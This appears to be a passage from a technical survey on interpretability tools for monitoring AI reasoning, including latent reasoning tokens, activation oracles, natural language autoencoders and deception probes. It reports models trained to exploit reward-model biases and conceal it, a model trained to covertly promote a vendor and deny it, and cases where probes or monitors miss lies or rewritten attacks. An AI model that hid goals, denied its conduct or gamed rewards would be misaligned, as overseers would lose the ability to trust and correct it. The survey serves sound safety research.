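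The logit lens can also fail in the late layers, where it should work best. In *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026), patches at layers 26 to 28 decoded to commas, "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component common to text in general, the same patches decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

Another problem is that the logit lens shows which word the model would put next, which may not describe the picture. When Krojer and colleagues tested a picture containing the printed word "couch", the lens returned "potato". A monitor that took this as a description of the picture would be wrong, even though the lens had worked as designed.

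### Comparing image tokens with words in context

LatentLens, the method that Krojer and colleagues propose, compares image tokens with the activations of words in sentences:

1. Run about three million short picture descriptions through the language model and store activations for their words at eight layers, with at most 20 examples per vocabulary entry.
2. Take the activation of an image token at the layer of interest.
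3. Find the five stored activations with the highest cosine similarity to it, from any layer, and return the words and descriptions they came from.

The method requires no training, and a search takes about 29 milliseconds per picture. GPT-5 judged whether at least one of the five words fitted the patch. Averaged over 15 models, it accepted 68% of image tokens with LatentLens and 24% with the logit lens. Comparing tokens with the model's table of input words gave 32%. For four combinations of language model and image encoder, Krojer and colleagues also tried the tuned lens:

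| Language model and encoder | LatentLens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B with DINOv2 | 77% | 7% | 6% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 74% | 11% | 7% |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 72% | 34% | 25% |
| LLaMA3-8B with SigLIP | 62% | 7% | 9% |

The advantage probably comes from comparing across layers. Image tokens entering the language model were most similar to words that the model had already processed for several layers, often 8 or 16. The logit lens compares every layer with the output vocabulary, so it misses this match.

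The scores depend on a lenient test, in which GPT-5 could accept a word for something elsewhere in the picture or for a loosely related idea. About 65% of the accepted readings named something visible in the patch, 19% were abstract and 16% referred to another part of the picture. When the projection had trained on only 800 examples, GPT-5 still accepted about 12% of readings, which roughly indicates how often it would accept a meaningless match. GPT-5 agreed with human annotators in 84% of cases.

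Results also varied between finished models. LatentLens could read 86% of tokens in Molmo-7B-D but only 33–35% in two larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Krojer and colleagues don't know why. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if larger models are generally harder to read, the method would work worst on the large models that most need monitoring.

### Splitting image tokens into features

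A single activation usually mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the activation from that list as x̂. Training minimises

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder doesn't need a question chosen in advance.

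Labelling visual features is difficult because a feature that responds to pictures of dogs might represent dogs, a breed or something the dogs are doing. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) therefore took autoencoders trained on text, with features that were already labelled, and applied them to image tokens in Gemma-2-2B, a language model they had connected to an image encoder without changing either one. The labels began to match the pictures well only around layer 18 of 26.

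Venhoff and colleagues compared image tokens with text features from the same layer. If early image tokens resemble text from later layers, that comparison would miss much of what the tokens contain. This may explain why their result seems to conflict with LatentLens, which could read image tokens from the first layer.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the late match is not universal either, as it did not appear in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They added a term to the projection's training that penalised image tokens the text autoencoder could not rebuild. This made the strongest features match the picture more than three times as often. Performance fell slightly in the smallest model but improved on most tests in LLaMA-3.1-8B.

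A feature's label can correctly name an object in an image even when the feature is most active elsewhere in the image. With the image encoder CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, the patch that most strongly activated an object's feature lay on that object only 20.1% of the time, compared with 92.7% with DINOv2. A monitor using the CLIP features might correctly detect that a picture contains a cat but get its location wrong.

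Kravets and colleagues also tested whether the model used the features by changing them, which gives stronger evidence than a matching label. Subtracting the direction for "dog" from selected patches, or adding the one for "cat", could change a description from a running dog to a running cat while leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

Researchers can also train autoencoders on images and text together, as *Line of Sight* (2025) does at five layers of a vision-language model. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports that images and text about the same kind of object often activate some of the same features in LLaVA 1.5, but calls this evidence preliminary.

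### Blocking attention to trace visual information

Researchers use attention blocking to trace how information moves through a model. They stop later positions from attending to chosen tokens at chosen layers, then measure how much accuracy falls. Neo and colleagues stopped the last position in the prompt from attending to an object and its surroundings in LLaVA 1.5. The model kept all its accuracy when they blocked only the early layers and 82% of it when they blocked the middle-to-late layers. It kept 67% even when they blocked every layer, which means that much of the information must have reached the answer through other positions.

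The route can be very different in models that also generate pictures. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) studied two such models, Chameleon and Emu3, trained on images and text from the start. In these models, much of the visual information passes through a single token, the marker that ends the picture. The table shows scores on VQAv2, a set of general questions about pictures.

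| Model | Nothing blocked | End marker blocked | Image tokens blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

Emu3 depended more on the image tokens for these questions, but more on the end marker when it wrote captions. Serra and colleagues then replaced the end marker's activation with the one from a picture of a different animal. Chameleon switched its answer to the other animal in about 90% of cases and Emu3 in about 75%, while LLaVA's answers didn't change.

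A monitor might therefore learn a lot from one position per picture in a model like Chameleon. Reading the image tokens themselves could be harder. LatentLens relies on finding text with similar activations, but Chameleon's image and text activations are nearly perpendicular at every layer, with a typical cosine similarity below 0.10. Krojer and colleagues leave models like this to future work.

Measuring attention is easier than blocking it, but less reliable. In Chameleon's middle and final layers, the last image token receives 66–86% of the text's attention to the picture, yet Serra and colleagues found almost no information in it about what the picture shows. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports that blocking attention to video and audio in a model's late layers did not reduce accuracy, even though some video tokens there received a lot of attention. But high attention does sometimes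 indicate which tokens matter. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026), blocking the image tokens with the most attention hurt LLaVA-1.5-7B considerably, while blocking those with the least made little difference.

### One patch followed through the layers

The four rows below use an example from Krojer and colleagues, an image patch on a church tower with a clock. The first two rows describe their results for this patch. Nobody has run every method on the same patch, so the other two rows give expected results based on the experiments on Gemma-2-2B and LLaVA 1.5.

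| Method | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | No useful words | Some relevant words |
| LatentLens | Phrases such as "large tower with clocks" | Similar phrases, usually with closer matches |
| Text-trained autoencoder | Features with unrelated labels | Perhaps a feature labelled "towers" or "buildings" |
| Blocking attention from the answer to the tower's patches | Little effect | Some loss of accuracy |

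LatentLens suggests that information about the tower is present from the start, and attention blocking suggests that the model uses it later to produce its answer. Someone using only the logit lens might conclude instead that the model recognises the tower late. None of the four rows shows what the model will do with the information.

A model may not use the information that its image tokens encode. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects. For a yellow car, their method checks at each layer how "yellow" ranks against other colours when the logit lens decodes the car's patches. If "yellow" ranks above nine out of ten alternatives, the patch scores 0.9 at that layer. A small classifier uses the scores from all layers to predict whether the information is present.

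When the models answered incorrectly, the correct information was present in an estimated 84.4% of cases for LLaVA and 70.0% for Qwen. After allowing for the classifier's mistakes, Veikherman and colleagues put the minimum at 77.5% and 61.0%. Making the model pay more attention to the object corrected twice as many errors when the classifier had found the information as when it had not. A monitor could therefore correctly read "red" from the patches on a traffic light while the model acts as if the light were green.

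### Tokens that the model made for itself

These experiments used pictures that people gave the models. The picture usually comes before the question and, as Veikherman and colleagues point out, a token can't attend to anything after it, so the image tokens contain nothing about the question. Tokens that a model generates while reasoning come later and can contain parts of the question, earlier conclusions or the next step. They are therefore more worth monitoring, but a reader can't check what they mean by looking at a patch of the picture.

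Training may also make latent visual tokens less readable. Krojer and colleagues trained one projection to help a model say whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, rather than to help it describe the picture. The share of readable tokens fell by 34 percentage points, and the remaining matches were generic words such as "upper" and "background". Training for latent visual tokens often includes a stage that rewards only correct answers, which does just as little to make the tokens resemble descriptions.

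No published studies appear to apply LatentLens or sparse autoencoders to visual tokens that a model generated while reasoning. The logit lens has been tested on such tokens once, in ReaLVR, and it returned the same meaningless character every time. Li and colleagues asked new questions about the content of Monet's latent tokens, with poor results.

The most detailed study of such tokens, *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), uses replacement and attention tests. The researchers trained a model, MVH, whose latent tokens should be unusually informative because their training targets combine summaries of the whole picture with details relevant to the question. MVH's tokens did vary more between questions than those of Monet and ILVR, with an average similarity of 0.68 compared with 0.96–0.97.

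Even so, the contents seemed to matter little. Across two versions each of MVH, Monet and ILVR, replacing them changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, which agrees with what Viveiros and colleagues found. Two further tests bear more directly on whether anyone could read a picture from these tokens:

- Guo and colleagues blanked the picture and gave MVH the latent tokens it had produced when it could see it. Accuracy rose only from 22.8% to 27.6%, compared with 84.5% with the picture. Few examples were suitable for this test, so the estimate is imprecise.
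- They inserted latent tokens from one question into another. The models gave the other question's answer in 5.3–12.7% of cases, below the 25% expected from guessing.

Much of the benefit of latent reasoning came from the markers around the latent tokens. In most tests of MVH and ILVR, keeping the markers and deleting everything between them preserved 78–100% of the correct answers gained from latent reasoning. The markers seem to make the model process the picture differently. In both MVH and ILVR, attention to the picture was more concentrated while the model produced latent tokens than while it answered. But imposing this attention pattern on the model did not reliably work better than concentrating its attention on random places.

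Latent vectors could also be decoded into pictures. *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) describes a decoder that turns visual vectors into sketches. The decoder was trained on features from an ordinary image encoder, so it should work best on vectors that still resemble those features. If outcome-based training has changed the vectors so that they no longer do, the decoder might draw a plausible sketch of something the model was not representing.

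### From naming an object to recovering a plan

Suppose an agent that manages a server sees a screenshot of a folder full of log files, and its latent visual tokens decode to "empty folder". If the reading is right, it shows that the model represents a folder without files, but not whether the model plans to bring about that state or is trying to avoid it. Even if the model does plan to delete the logs, the decoded words don't show whether the user asked for more disk space or the model is hiding what it did earlier.

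The methods above have mainly succeeded at naming objects and their properties. Nouns make up 45–50% of LatentLens matches. The method can return only phrases from its collection, which describes things like cows in a field and the doors of pickup trucks. A developer could add sentences about plans and motives, but a close match would not show that the model had that plan or motive. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether even their ordinary readings affect what a model does.

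To test whether a method can read a model's plan from its latent tokens, researchers would need tasks where the model sees the same picture but has reason to act differently. The method would have to predict the action better than a monitor could from the picture and the instructions alone. Researchers could then move the tokens from one run to another and check whether the action changes to match, as the answer did when Serra and colleagues swapped the end marker. Testing for intent would also require cases where the action is the same but the purpose differs, such as deleting logs on request and deleting them to hide something. None of the studies above tried this. In the models that Guo and colleagues tested, swapping latent tokens did not carry over even a multiple-choice answer, so those tokens may not contain a plan.

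## Translating hidden reasoning into text

Hidden steps are easiest to translate in small models that learned arithmetic from written solutions, because researchers know which intermediate numbers to expect. For plans or suspicions in a large model, researchers train other language models to describe its activations in ordinary sentences, which are much harder to check than numbers.

### Reading continuous thoughts with the logit lens

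Continuous thoughts come from the model's last layer, so the logit lens can decode them directly. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) applied this method to Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

In one problem, a man eats 2 yogurts a day, and 4 yogurts cost $5. How much does he spend in 30 days? The solution is 2 × 30 = 60 yogurts, 60 ÷ 4 = 15 sets of four, and 15 × 5 = 75 dollars. For CODI on GPT-2, the most likely token at each hidden position was:

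| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 60 | 17 | 15 | 2 | 15 | >> | 15 | 75 |

Both intermediate results appear in the right order, but the multiplication and division signs are missing. Someone who didn't know the solution couldn't tell that the 15 matters and the 17 apparently doesn't.

To check many problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that works backwards from the answer, looking for the numbers of a correct solution in the question and among the ten most likely tokens at each position. When the model had answered correctly, the program found a complete solution in 93% of cases for Coconut on GPT-2 and 65–71% for the other three models. When the program looked for solutions to unrelated problems instead, it found one in only 2–8% of cases, even with five attempts per problem.

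Longer solutions were harder to recover. For Coconut on GPT-2, the recovery rate fell from 99% for two-step problems to 38% for five-step ones. Some failures come from the program's assumptions. In one problem, the model added three numbers at once, so a subtotal the program searched for never appeared. Other steps may be absent from the vectors. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studied CODI with the logit lens, probes and patching (replacing activations with ones from another run). According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, it found the intermediate results of short calculations but not the middle results of longer ones.

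### When the correct steps decode but the answer is wrong

In another problem, Bailey gets $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the model has to work out how much she had at the start. The correct steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. In Coconut on GPT-2, 40 was the most likely token at one hidden position, 100 was second at a later one, and 60 was among the top ten at the answer. The search program therefore found the complete correct solution. But the model answered 140, apparently because it added 40 to 100 instead of subtracting. The token 140 was already the most likely one at a hidden position before the answer.

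Someone who had looked only at the top tokens would have noticed the mistake, but someone looking for the expected solution would have found it and been wrongly reassured. This risk is common, since the program found a correct solution in 24–36% of the problems that the models got wrong. A monitor that looks for an innocent explanation of an agent's action could make the same error.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe's other method can be used without knowing the solution. It takes the most likely number at each position, lists calculations that could produce it, and tests them by changing the question. In one problem, a thought decoded to 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10. If the 5 in the question becomes a 6, the first calculation gives 16 and the second gives 18. Over three such changes, the decoded number matched the first calculation every time and the second only once.

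For Coconut on GPT-2, this method found a full chain of calculations in 93% of correctly answered problems when each step had to pass at least one of three tests, and in 67% when each step had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 percentage points lower when the answer was wrong, so a missing chain could be a sign that the answer is wrong. Coconut on Llama was much harder to read, with rates up to 49 points lower than on GPT-2.

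These tests still don't show that the model uses the vectors. Aswal and colleagues found correct intermediate results more often in their pause-token model than in CODI, even though the pause-token model has no feedback and depended much less on its hidden steps. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), however, reports that a simple linear map can reconstruct the written steps from latent vectors, and that shifting the vectors along directions found by probes improved the model's reasoning.

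These results may depend on how the models learned. Coconut and CODI train on written solutions, which encourages their latent thoughts to resemble those solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the logit lens may not work on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

### Looking for steps in a looped model

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for similar steps in Huginn, the looped model that repeats a block of four layers. They gave it problems such as (9 + 8) × 2, told it to answer without writing out any steps, and ran 16 loops. If Huginn calculates in stages, the intermediate result (17) should become likely before the final result (34).

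Lu and colleagues found no such order. In 67 problems that Huginn answered correctly, both numbers rose quickly in rank during the early loops, and the final result generally ranked higher. Around the sixth loop, the two swapped places in most problems. The researchers suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but did not investigate further.

They also found that the translation depended heavily on the method. Besides the logit lens they used a "coda lens", which runs a state through Huginn's two closing layers before decoding it. The two lenses gave very different words for the same states:

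| State | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| After the first repeated layer | "5", "3", "1", "answer" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
| After the fourth repeated layer | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | "6", "5", "1", "7", "2" |

The fourth layer's output looks like nonsense when read with only the logit lens. Anyone monitoring a looped model this way would have to test the lens separately on each layer.

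The experiment is weak evidence about looped models in general, because Huginn is bad at arithmetic when it doesn't write out its reasoning. It solved only 19% of the simple problems. On GSM8K it stayed below 5% at every loop count from 4 to 256, compared with 25% or 38% with written reasoning, depending on how strict the grading was. So there may have been little hidden calculation to find. Lu and colleagues also acknowledge that their tools could have missed something subtler.

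The choice of lens also affects what can be read from continuous thoughts. *Latent reasoning sprint 1 tuned lens and logit lens on CODI*, a LessWrong post, uses a problem in which a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The logit lens showed the correct intermediate numbers, 8 and 16. The tuned lens also showed a 10, which the post treats as the final answer. The correct answer is 24, so the 10 may have been noise or a mistake by the model.

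### Training a decoder together with the model

The decoder that Wei and colleagues train alongside the reasoning model in SIM-CoT can translate whole steps. It is a language model of the same design as the reasoning model, and its training loss for a single thought z is

loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the t-th token of the written step. A complete equation is more informative than the output of the logit lens, which rarely recovers the operators.

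The decoder never sees the question, so it can't solve the whole problem itself and present the result as the model's reasoning. But it could still fill in gaps. If a thought contained only 12, 5 and a minus sign, the decoder could compute the 7 itself, and its output would look the same as if the model had computed it. And because the decoder learned only from correct steps, it might turn a faulty thought into a correct equation.

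A stronger decoder doesn't necessarily help. With a decoder of its own size, a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B improved its accuracy on GSM8K from 52.7% to 56.1%. With decoders of 3 and 8 billion parameters, its accuracy fell to about 50%. Wei and colleagues think the larger decoders may represent information too differently from the CODI model.

### Models that answer questions about activations

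A decoder like SIM-CoT's can only write the kind of step it was trained to write. LatentQA is more flexible because it trains a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a broader mix of tasks and named them activation oracles.

In a typical training example, an assistant has an instruction to bring up a paradox from quantum mechanics. The oracle receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "How does the assistant engage the user?" The researchers know the right answer because they know the instruction. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), standard training also includes yes-or-no classification tasks and practice in predicting the text before or after a series of activations.

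Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on tasks far from the training data. In one, another model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified the goal of the game and the secret word from that model's activations. Adding more varied training tasks consistently improved the oracles.

It is hard to tell where an oracle's answer comes from. *Building Better Activation Oracles* warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and base its answer on that text. In the Taboo game, for example, an oracle that recovered hints about leaves and branches could guess "tree" even if the activations did not contain the word. An oracle that works this way adds little for a monitor that already has the text. The paper suggests giving oracles activations from several layers and positions and training them on text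 that the target model wrote itself.

The question can also influence the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles for *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simply rewording the question shifted scores by about 10%. One oracle made up an explanation about memorable brand names when asked about a response concerning electronic locks. They caution that their minimal training recipe probably made both problems worse.

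Oracles usually explain the activations of only the model they come from, but *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) trains a single 4-billion-parameter decoder to explain activations from several models.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs someone to think of the right question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work mainly at Anthropic, developed natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to describe an activation without a question. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Training works as follows:

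1. The model reads some text, and the software records an activation h from a middle or late layer.
2. The verbalizer receives h in place of a word's vector and writes a description of it, less than 500 tokens long.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error and uses reinforcement learning to reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to small errors.

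The objective is to minimise the average squared distance between the two vectors:

error = average of |h − ĥ|²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − error / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives an FVE of 1. If guessing h̄ gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

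A verbalizer that starts from an unmodified copy of the model writes nonsense, because the copy has never received an activation as input. So both parts first train on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 writes of the text leading up to each activation. This gives an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, which joint training then raises to 0.6–0.8. The descriptions also became more informative for the three Claude models in the study, though sometimes only slightly. For example, accuracy for Opus 4.6 on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%.

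Anthropic used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker long before it answered. This led the auditors to training examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a calculation with a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA suggested that Opus had calculated 491 in advance and relied on that. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much internal features contribute to an output, supported this explanation.

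NLAs require too much compute for constant monitoring. They generate around 500 tokens for every activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to translate every position in a transcript of more than about ten thousand tokens. Joint training for Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### Fluent translations can be wrong

A verbalizer can convincingly describe something that isn't there. Given a text about Korean history, the Opus 4.6 NLA named a historical source that the text did not mention. Such errors were common, and further training did not make them rarer. Broad themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could establish this only for claims about the text, because they have no comparable way to check claims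 about what the model is thinking.

A translation can also omit the most important point. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, yet the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention this suspicion. A verbalizer may be unable to express some information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, that other methods can detect but the model can't describe.

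A more fundamental problem is that training rewards descriptions for encoding an activation, whether or not they are true. The verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a private code in which, for example, "the text mentions a king" stands for something unrelated to kings. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested this in an artificial setting where the correct description was known exactly. Pairs trained together consistently developed private codes in which the reconstruction depended on false statements. Two natural changes to the training did not solve the problem.

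### How well the checks work

A good reconstruction score shows that a description carries information about the activation, but a description can identify an activation without explaining what it represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the reconstructor's internal state comes from reading a description inside a fixed prompt, so it differs from the original model's state, and a learned conversion has to map one to the other.

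Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording or order. It is weaker evidence against codes made of false statements, because a false claim such as "the text mentions a king" keeps its meaning through all three changes. When the researchers deleted individual claims, deleting true ones hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

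Causal checks ask whether changing a description changes what the model does. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation:

new h = h + α |h| × Δ / |Δ|

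where Δ is the edited reconstruction minus the original one, and α sets the strength. This worked about half the time, giving lines that ended in "mouse" or "house". But adding a "mouse" direction could make the word more likely whether or not the model had been planning a rhyme.

Their other edit is more convincing. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, Opus gave odd numbers more often, although the edit contained no instruction to do so. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the experiment apparently does not replicate on the public version of the model.

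The most practical check uses a model whose secret the researchers know. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a fictitious Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training). They then taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. AI auditing agents had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting these biases. Agents that could only talk to the model and use an NLA sometimes succeeded without seeing any training data, whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. In a typical success, the model added chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA described this as a known reward-model bias.

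The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the individual biases, and one trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the deceptive model, so its weights already contained the fictitious study, and it may have drawn on that memory as well as on the activation. An auditor would still learn the secret, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that the NLA can read thoughts accurately.

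*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter test, for knowledge that a model can't or won't state when asked. In one case, Qwen3-8B has to identify the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. It reads the essay and answers 32 phrasings of the question, and the test compares these answers with those the model gives when it reads only translations of a few activations.

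There appear to be no published results for activation oracles or NLAs on continuous thoughts. The training method would need to change, because an NLA starts by learning from summaries of the preceding text. For a continuous thought, that text may be only the question, so a summary would teach the verbalizer to restate the question rather than describe the hidden step. Developers of Coconut or CODI could instead use the written solutions those models learned from, as SIM-CoT does. This option would not exist for a model that learned to reason in vectors without written solutions.

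## Detecting behaviour from activations, with or without a written trace

A monitor that only has to detect one specific behaviour, such as lying, may not need the model's reasoning translated into text. A probe can detect the behaviour directly from the activations, whether the model reasons in text, in vectors or not at all.

### From a probe to a monitor

A developer turns a probe into a monitor as follows:

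1. Train the probe on activations from labelled examples with and without the behaviour. A long conversation has an activation at every position and layer, so the probe has to pool them into a single score.
2. Set a threshold using harmless examples. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, this is the score that only 1% of them exceed.
3. Decide what happens after an alarm, for example whether to block the response or pass it to a more expensive monitor.

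One common way to pool positions is attention pooling. At each position i, the probe computes a value vᵢ, which reflects how strongly the activation suggests the behaviour, and a query qᵢ, which determines how much the position counts:

score = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(qⱼ)

A probe that uses several layers can do this for each layer and take a weighted sum of the results.

How a probe combines scores across tokens matters most for long texts. Suppose a harmful request takes up 10 tokens of a 10,000-token prompt, and a probe scores those tokens 5 and all the others 0. The average over the whole prompt is 0.005, but the highest average over any 10 consecutive tokens is 5. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in tests of probes for cyberattack requests at Google DeepMind. On very long prompts, a linear probe that averaged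 over all tokens missed 99% of attacks, while one that combined attention with a sliding window missed 3%. Taking the highest score can instead cause false positives, and one probe that did this flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts.

The threshold depends on how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks, because attacks are rare. A threshold may stop working when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes a check that needs no new labels, in which the developer runs harmless prompts through the updated model and counts how many score above the old threshold. This measures the new false-alarm rate, but not how much misbehaviour the probe misses after the update.

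### Deception and high-stakes prompts

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on a model's activations as it completed simple factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. They reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at AISI and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classified a whole response by its average score. After they corrected this, the probe detected 73.2%. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) also found that versions of these probes performed very unevenly in tests involving role-play and beliefs.

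McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, looked for conversations in which a model's output could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained probes on examples written by GPT-4o, using activations from one layer of Llama 3.3 70B. The probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91 on six other datasets, with about a millionth of the computation a language-model monitor needs. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. Single words caused some errors. The probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without "emergency". Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probe's performance.

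Lies a model learns in training can be harder to detect than lies it tells on instruction. Cooney and colleagues trained models to hide things such as a belief about the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. For the Goldowsky-Dill probe, the median fell from 0.85 on instructed lies to 0.52 on trained ones, where 0.5 is chance. The team's own probe, trained on activations from the model's answer to the question "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they could still partly rank lies above honest answers, but their thresholds no longer separated the two well.

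More varied training data may help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the final response contained a knowing falsehood. To monitor an agent, they added a question after each step, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the agent's answer, once as "yes" and once as "no", and compared the probe's scores. On Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, their best probe caught 25–28 percentage points more of the steps towards a hidden task than a monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Both thresholds were set on the test data to give a 1% false-alarm rate, so the rates may be worse in practice.

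The same study shows how a lie-detection probe can miss a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers but 2% of its denials to free users, so an audit that tested only conversations with free users would have missed the goal. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal while serving free users.

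### Probes in deployed systems

The two 2026 reports on probes for production systems are about people misusing a model, not its hidden reasoning. The findings of Kramár and colleagues informed probes that Google deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini. On short prompts, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests and missed 8.6% of attacks. It missed 42% when another model had rewritten the attacks as stories.

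A probe takes less compute than a language model monitor, so it can classify the clear cases and pass only the uncertain ones to the language model. Kramár and colleagues found that passing on 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the difference was within a wide margin of uncertainty.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a system that uses a linear probe to screen every conversation for attempts to get weapons information out of the model. Suspicious conversations go to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system without probes. Because the first stage only sends conversations to the second, its false alarms use extra computation but don't block users.

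### Comparing monitors on written and latent reasoning

The models in the studies above did not reason in continuous thoughts. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared monitors on four kinds of model built from Llama 3.2 1B. One answered directly, one wrote out its reasoning, and the other two used CODI and SIM-CoT, which replace the written steps with vectors. The tasks were GSM8K and ECQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions.

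The monitors had to detect whether a hint had changed the model's answer. The hint was a remark from the user, such as "I think the answer is 1020 but I'm curious to hear what you think". If y₀ is the answer without the hint and y₁ the answer with it, the label is

Y = 1 if y₁ = hint and y₀ ≠ y₁; otherwise Y = 0

For example, Y is 1 if the model answers 900 without the hint and 1020 with it, but 0 if it answers 1020 both times. The monitor gets only the run with the hint, so it has to tell these cases apart without knowing y₀. The hint was always correct. A model rarely reaches a particular wrong answer by itself, so with wrong hints the monitor could have just checked whether the answer matched the hint.

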